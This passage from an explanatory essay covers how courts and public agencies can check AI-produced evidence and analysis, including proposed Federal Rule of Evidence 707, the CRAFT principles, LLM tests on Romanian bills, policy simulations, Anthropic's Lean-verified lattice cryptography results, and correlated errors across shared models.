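An accurate method can still fail the last requirement. Suppose facial recognition software matches two different people once in every 100,000 comparisons. If detectives already have a suspect and compare his face with a burglar's on film, a match is strong evidence. If they search a database of a million drivers, they should expect about ten innocent people to match, so a match alone is weak evidence.

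Rule 702 also applies to experts who use AI to form their opinions. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* describes a multimillion-dollar lawsuit in which a witness used ChatGPT to help create his report. A lawyer can question such a witness about how he used it, but this safeguard disappears if no expert testifies.

### Proposed Rule 707

It is less clear which test applies when a party offers an AI's output without an expert. Judge Jesse Furman chairs the committee that drafts changes to the federal evidence rules. His *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) gives the example of a witness who merely "pressed the button" on a facial recognition system and has no idea how it works. Furman writes that an AI's unreliability may be hidden in its program, and that nobody can cross-examine the AI. A lawyer could question a chatbot in court, but whether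 it sticks to its answer under pressure depends heavily on the chatbot.

The committee's answer was a new Rule 707. The version it published in August 2025 applied Rule 702's four requirements to any "machine-generated" output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. After public comment, the committee rewrote the rule to cover only artificial intelligence. Under the revised draft, a party that offers such output without an expert witness must

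- meet the same four requirements
- ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, although a judge may accept other proof "in exceptional circumstances"
- give the other side reasonable notice.

The draft exempts facts that courts already accept without proof, such as distances on Google Maps.

Under a draft note to the rule, judges should consider whether the training data represent the people in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether others can reproduce the output. They should also consider whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested it, and whether the other side knows as much about the process as it would about a human expert's reasoning. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the evidence. But an expert can overcome this by explaining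 how the developer trained the system and presenting studies that show a low error rate. The committee accepts, as defenders of AlphaFold2 do, that a good enough record of accuracy can make up for a missing explanation.

Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* describes one of the committee's examples, an AI diagnostic report offered in a malpractice case to show that a doctor missed a diagnosis. Suppose the woman with the rash does have lupus and sues her doctor, and her lawyer wants to show the jury the chatbot's reply. Under the revised rule, he would need evidence that the chatbot is accurate for patients who type in their symptoms, and he probably couldn't find any. He might not be able to reproduce the reply either, because the developer may have replaced the model. He would do better to call a rheumatologist, who could also testify on whether a competent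 doctor would have suspected lupus. The chatbot's reply wouldn't prove that, even if it was correct.

### Why the rule stalled

The committee received 59 written comments on the published version. Three supported it without reservation, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it.

Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called the rule redundant because the existing rules on expert testimony already handle sophisticated computer analysis. Andrea Roth, a law professor who advised the committee, disagreed. Police use Cellebrite software to copy data from phones, and it can also analyse the data, for example to identify the owner's key contacts. Roth told the committee that a judge could now admit such an analysis through a lay witness without applying Rule 702.

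The Department of Justice opposed the rule, arguing that this problem has yet to appear in court and that judges can already insist on an expert. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, said that her colleagues are seeing such evidence now. The existing rules may therefore be adequate when the judge is alert, but they don't guarantee that. ACTL's *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* reports that the American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule to stop parties from using AI to bypass the safeguards for human experts.

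Many commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad, since it might cover emails and faxes. The revised draft uses a 2020 statute's definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. This definition is still very broad and seems to include a car's satnav.

Others saw the rule as encouraging parties to skip the human expert. The Washington Legal Foundation's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) argues that the text would let in more unreliable testimony. By stating when a party may offer AI output without an expert, the rule does imply that this is sometimes allowed, and some parties would like to save the expert's fee and avoid cross-examination.

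The revised draft only partly answers this. A party would ordinarily need an expert to satisfy the judge, but could then show the output to the jury without calling a witness whom the other side could cross-examine. The committee considered a stricter version that also required an expert at trial, but its members preferred the looser one. The stricter version seems better for now, because jurors are in much the same position as the ordinary users who failed to tell good AI answers from bad ones in experiments. The draft note suggests that judges tell jurors that machine evidence can be wrong, but general warnings of this kind have done little to help chatbot users.

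If machines had their own standards, courts would test the same AI output differently depending on whether an expert presented it. Some critics still wanted the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules to start again with standards written for machines. A witness quoted in the committee's *Jan 15 Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) objected to making readers translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" for algorithms.

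On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule, and to discuss the revised draft with technical experts and lawyers in the autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years.

The conference, held in Boston on 15 October, also covered a draft rule on deepfakes, which are AI-generated recordings or documents passed off as genuine. That is a different problem, because an AI's diagnosis can be wrong without being forged. Only 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey had encountered a deepfake challenge, but *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports the company's warning that courts may be unable to detect such fakes.

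Both drafts still seem stalled after the conference. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project amid disputes over the burden on lawyers and how to define AI. Ontario may move faster. Its Civil Rules Committee expected to have draft text on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes in November, according to *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026).

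American judges can use the draft note's questions without waiting for a new rule. The same questions would suit an agency deciding whether to accept an AI's analysis.

### Five principles for policymakers

An agency that uses AI to prepare a policy usually has no opposing lawyer to challenge the output, so it needs its own safeguards. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026), a July paper from Stellenbosch University in South Africa, proposes five principles: control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. It compares a language model to a calculator that returns a plausible answer instead of an exact one.

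Control means officials decide what to use the model for, which data it receives and whose computers it runs on, instead of accepting the provider's defaults. They must also remain able to do the work without it.

Rigour means treating all of a model's output as unverified until someone has checked it against original sources and a human expert has tested it. Full checking is hard when the model has done more work than people could. For example, checking how it sorted 40,000 replies to a public consultation would mean sorting them all again. Staff could instead sort a random 400 and compare their results with the model's. If the model had misread 5% of the replies, they would find about 20 mistakes, enough to show roughly how often it errs and whether it tends to misread the same kind of reply.

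Accountability requires a named person to answer for each decision the model contributed to. Fourie and colleagues add that this is possible only where control and rigour are already in place. For example, an official who signs 50 AI-drafted assessments a day can take the blame for a bad one, but she can't have done much to prevent it.

To be fair, officials must work out whom the model has left out or misrepresented, and look elsewhere for information about them. A model trained mostly on text from a few rich countries may contain little information about how people in a poor district use a clinic. Officials might learn the missing facts by visiting the clinic, but they won't get them by asking the model to be more balanced.

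Transparency means disclosing how officials used the model, with more detail if it contributed to the substance than if it only corrected the grammar. Deloitte's report to the Australian government would have fallen well short of this standard. Fourie and colleagues follow their own advice by disclosing that a language model drafted their summary table and helped with the final editing.

These principles are sensible, but they are not backed by evidence that agencies following them make fewer mistakes. Rigour is the most important principle for accuracy, but also the easiest for a busy office to claim it has followed when it hasn't. Planting errors in AI opinions would show whether the office's staff really check them, as it would with a hospital's reviewers.

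### Models and Romanian bills

In *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, Lucau and Voicu (2026) tested how well models understand the reasons for real legislation. They took 15 Romanian law proposals, each with an official memorandum explaining why it was needed. They showed six models the proposed changes and asked each model, five times per proposal, to write the most likely memorandum. Another language model then scored the 450 results from 1 to 5 for closeness to the original.

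Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of GPT-5 averaged about 4.6, and three of Meta's Llama models averaged between 3.75 and 4.0. The models did best on procedural amendments and laws implementing EU directives, which follow familiar templates and averaged 4.53. They did worst on proposals with a particular local history, for which they tended to write plausible reasons that had little to do with the actual politics. One such proposal, which set aside money for a specific religious institution, averaged 3.93.

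Claude Haiku 4.5 scored higher for covering the right arguments (4.45) than for factual accuracy (4.09). Lucau and Voicu describe invented article numbers and wrong dates in otherwise competent documents. They call this a "competence trap" because a legislator's assistant who sees the right structure and terminology may stop checking.

The models' scores are probably too high. The judging model never gave a score below 3 and tended to score longer answers higher. The three leading models wrote about twice as much as the others, which may explain part of their lead. Lucau and Voicu also point out that a judge trained on similar text may miss the same errors as the models it is judging.

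Official memoranda are also a flawed yardstick because they contain only the reasons that a bill's sponsors chose to give, and the sponsors may have had others. A model that reproduced a memorandum perfectly would be good at predicting official justifications, but a legislator deciding how to vote needs to know whether the bill is wise and who would lose by it. The models are well behind today's best, but they were least reliable on unfamiliar local questions, where a legislator is most likely to need advice, and their answers there sounded no less sure.

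### Simulating the public

Some researchers have language models play the people whom a policy would affect. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, see two dangers. An accurate simulation can still do harm, since a model of how immigrants behave could help a government plan deportations as well as housing support. A simulation can also be wrong without anybody noticing, because nobody can observe the effects of a policy that was never adopted.

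Testing a simulation on past policies has limited value because the model may pass by reproducing results that were in its training data.

Luo and colleagues want governments to accept three preconditions:

1. **Do not treat simulations of marginalised populations as neutral technical outputs.** Past discrimination shapes the data, and a simulation can enter its effects into the record as a technical finding. Later modellers may then calibrate their own work against it.
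2. **Do not simulate populations without their participation.** People should help to choose the scenarios and outcomes before anyone builds the model, because they may notice false assumptions that technical reviewers miss.
3. **Do not simulate without accountability.** The record should show who commissioned the simulation, who chose the scenarios and who validated it. The party that commissioned it should not control the validation, and people affected should have a formal way to contest the results.

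Independent validation is the easiest of these demands to defend, and it should apply to every simulation that influences a decision. Full participation is harder to justify as a universal requirement. It makes sense for a housing programme, where the residents are known and there is time to consult them, but it would be difficult for a simulation of how a crowd leaves a stadium, where delay could lead to deaths.

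Luo and colleagues also worry that simulations turn political questions into technical ones. A simulation might predict that closing a rural hospital would save money and lengthen ambulance journeys by 12 minutes. Even if both predictions were right, legislators would still have to decide whether the saving was worth the longer journeys.

### Anthropic's lattice results

A cryptography case from late 2026 shows how much of an AI's expert opinion an institution can accept without trusting the AI. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers of results that an unreleased Claude model had found in lattice cryptography, which governments are adopting because it should resist attacks by quantum computers. One paper described a new attack, and three supported the security of some kinds of lattice system, according to The Record's *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers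 say* (2026).

A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given position is easy with a good description of the grid but extremely hard with only a bad one. In lattice-based cryptography, the secret key works like the good description. Practical systems use "structured" lattices, whose extra symmetry makes keys shorter but might also give an attacker something to exploit.

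The proofs were written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematics. A small program confirms that each step of a proof follows from the axioms and the earlier steps. Anyone can run the check, and the result is the same whether a person or an AI wrote the proof. The AI's track record, its confident tone and Anthropic's commercial interests therefore don't affect whether a proof is valid. Readers have to trust the checking program, but it is the same one for every proof and many people have examined it.

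A checked proof can still mislead if the formal statement doesn't mean what readers think. If someone defined "secure system" so strictly that no system qualified, the theorem "every secure system is unbreakable" would be true, easy to prove and useless. A cryptographer therefore has to read the definitions and the final statement, though these are usually far shorter than the proof.

The main result was a quasi-polynomial-time quantum algorithm for certain structured-lattice problems. "Quasi-polynomial" describes how the number of steps grows as the problem gets bigger, which is faster than any fixed power of its size but much slower than exponential growth. The label alone doesn't tell an official whether a real system is in danger. Take a problem of size *n* = 1,024, and two algorithms that both count as quasi-polynomial:

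*n* to the power log₂ *n* = 1,024¹⁰ = 2¹⁰⁰ steps

*n* to the power ½ log₂ *n* = 1,024⁵ = 2⁵⁰ steps

A machine performing a billion billion steps per second would need about 40,000 years for the first and about a thousandth of a second for the second. Someone therefore had to work out what the theorem meant for the systems people use, and a panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026), did so in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*. It found that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the US standards for exchanging keys and signing messages. The panel expects the attack to improve but still advises governments to continue moving to cryptography designed to resist quantum computers.

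On 3 December, NIST, the US agency that issued the standards, said in its *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* (2026) that it had assessed the results and remained confident in the standards.

The different questions in this case call for different kinds of checking:

| Question | How people outside Anthropic can answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the proof establish the formal statement? | Run the proof checker |
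| Does the formal statement match the claim in the paper? | Have a cryptographer read the definitions |
| Does the attack break ML-KEM or ML-DSA? | Compare the problem in the proof with the ones the standards rely on, and estimate the cost of an attack |
| Will somebody improve the attack? | Ask experts for a forecast |
| Should governments change their plans? | Weigh the forecast against the cost and risk of switching |

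Only the first answer requires no expertise. A government department without cryptographers must defer to the panel or NIST on the next three questions. It might discount NIST's confidence slightly, because NIST chose the standards, but the panel agreed with NIST. On the last question, the department can act sensibly without being sure of the forecast, because preparing a replacement for ML-KEM is worthwhile even if the attack will probably never improve enough to threaten it.

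Another announcement that week was much harder to check. US officials urged a faster switch because of unpublished discoveries about the cryptography now in use, although they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that these discoveries were separate from Anthropic's results, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Outsiders can't verify even the basic claim, so they have to decide how far to trust the officials.

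Most expert questions, such as whether a patient has lupus, have no proof that a computer can check. But institutions can often separate out a part that anyone can verify. A medicines agency could require an AI-produced safety analysis to include the program that calculated each figure, then run that program on the original trial data, which would catch an invented number. The agency's scientists would still have to judge whether the trial had lasted long enough to reveal a slow-acting side effect.

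### When many institutions use the same model

A patient with one question mainly needs to know how often an AI is wrong. Institutions also need to know whether it is wrong in the same cases as the AIs others use, because institutions often catch one another's mistakes.

Suppose agencies in three countries assess the same drug, and each uses an AI that misses a dangerous side effect 5% of the time. If any of them notices the danger, it warns the others. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it with a probability of

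0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125

or one in 8,000. If they all use the same model and it makes the same mistake each time, the probability is 5%, or one in 20. Each agency is exactly as accurate as before, so none of them would find the problem by auditing its own work, but the three together are 400 times as likely to miss the danger.

Buying models from different companies helps only to the extent that the models' errors have different causes. Suppose 2 percentage points of each model's 5% error rate come from something all the models share, such as a flawed study in their training data. The three agencies will then all miss the danger about 2% of the time. Adding more models would hardly lower that rate, but a human team that goes back to the raw trial data might lower it, even if the team's own error rate is higher than 5%.

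When deciding whether to defer to a model, a regulator should consider whether other agencies rely on it too. Always following the most accurate model may be best for one agency's own decisions, but if every agency does so, the same rare mistakes go uncorrected everywhere. Shared models also help dishonest applicants, who could test versions of an application on the model until one passed, then submit that version in every country.

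In 2025 NIST selected HQC, an encryption algorithm based on error-correcting codes, as a backup for the lattice-based ML-KEM, so that a breakthrough against lattices wouldn't defeat both. Medicines agencies could reduce the risk of all making the same mistake by agreeing that at least one of them will assess each major drug without the AI model the others use.

One advantage of shared models is that an agency that discovers an error can tell the others exactly what to look for. Agencies should therefore report AI errors to one another, as airlines do with faults in a common type of aircraft.

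### Keeping the ability to do the work

None of this works if the agency no longer employs people who could do the assessment themselves. Fourie and colleagues warn that officials may lose analytical and drafting skills as they rely on models, and that agencies may come to depend on systems whose terms can change without notice. A developer can withdraw a model, raise its price or change its behaviour, and an agency with no alternative would have to accept that.

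An agency needs its own experts even if using AI doesn't erode the skills of experienced professionals. The evidence on that is mixed, as the colonoscopy studies showed, but senior assessors retire, and their replacements may never have learned to assess a drug without AI. A newcomer who has only edited AI drafts would find it hard to recognise a bad one.

An agency could maintain its staff's skills by having them fully assess a random sample of applications before they see the AI's assessments. With 600 applications a year, a 5% sample is 30. Comparing the two sets of assessments would also test the model. If it made a serious mistake in a tenth of applications, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one. If the rate were one in a hundred, the chance would fall to 26%, so the agency would have to combine several years' results or take a bigger sample. Junior staff should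 do some of these assessments under supervision, since they have the most to learn.

The agency should also switch the model off for a week now and then, as hospitals test their backup generators. Work would slow down, but managers would learn which tasks nobody on staff can still do without the model.
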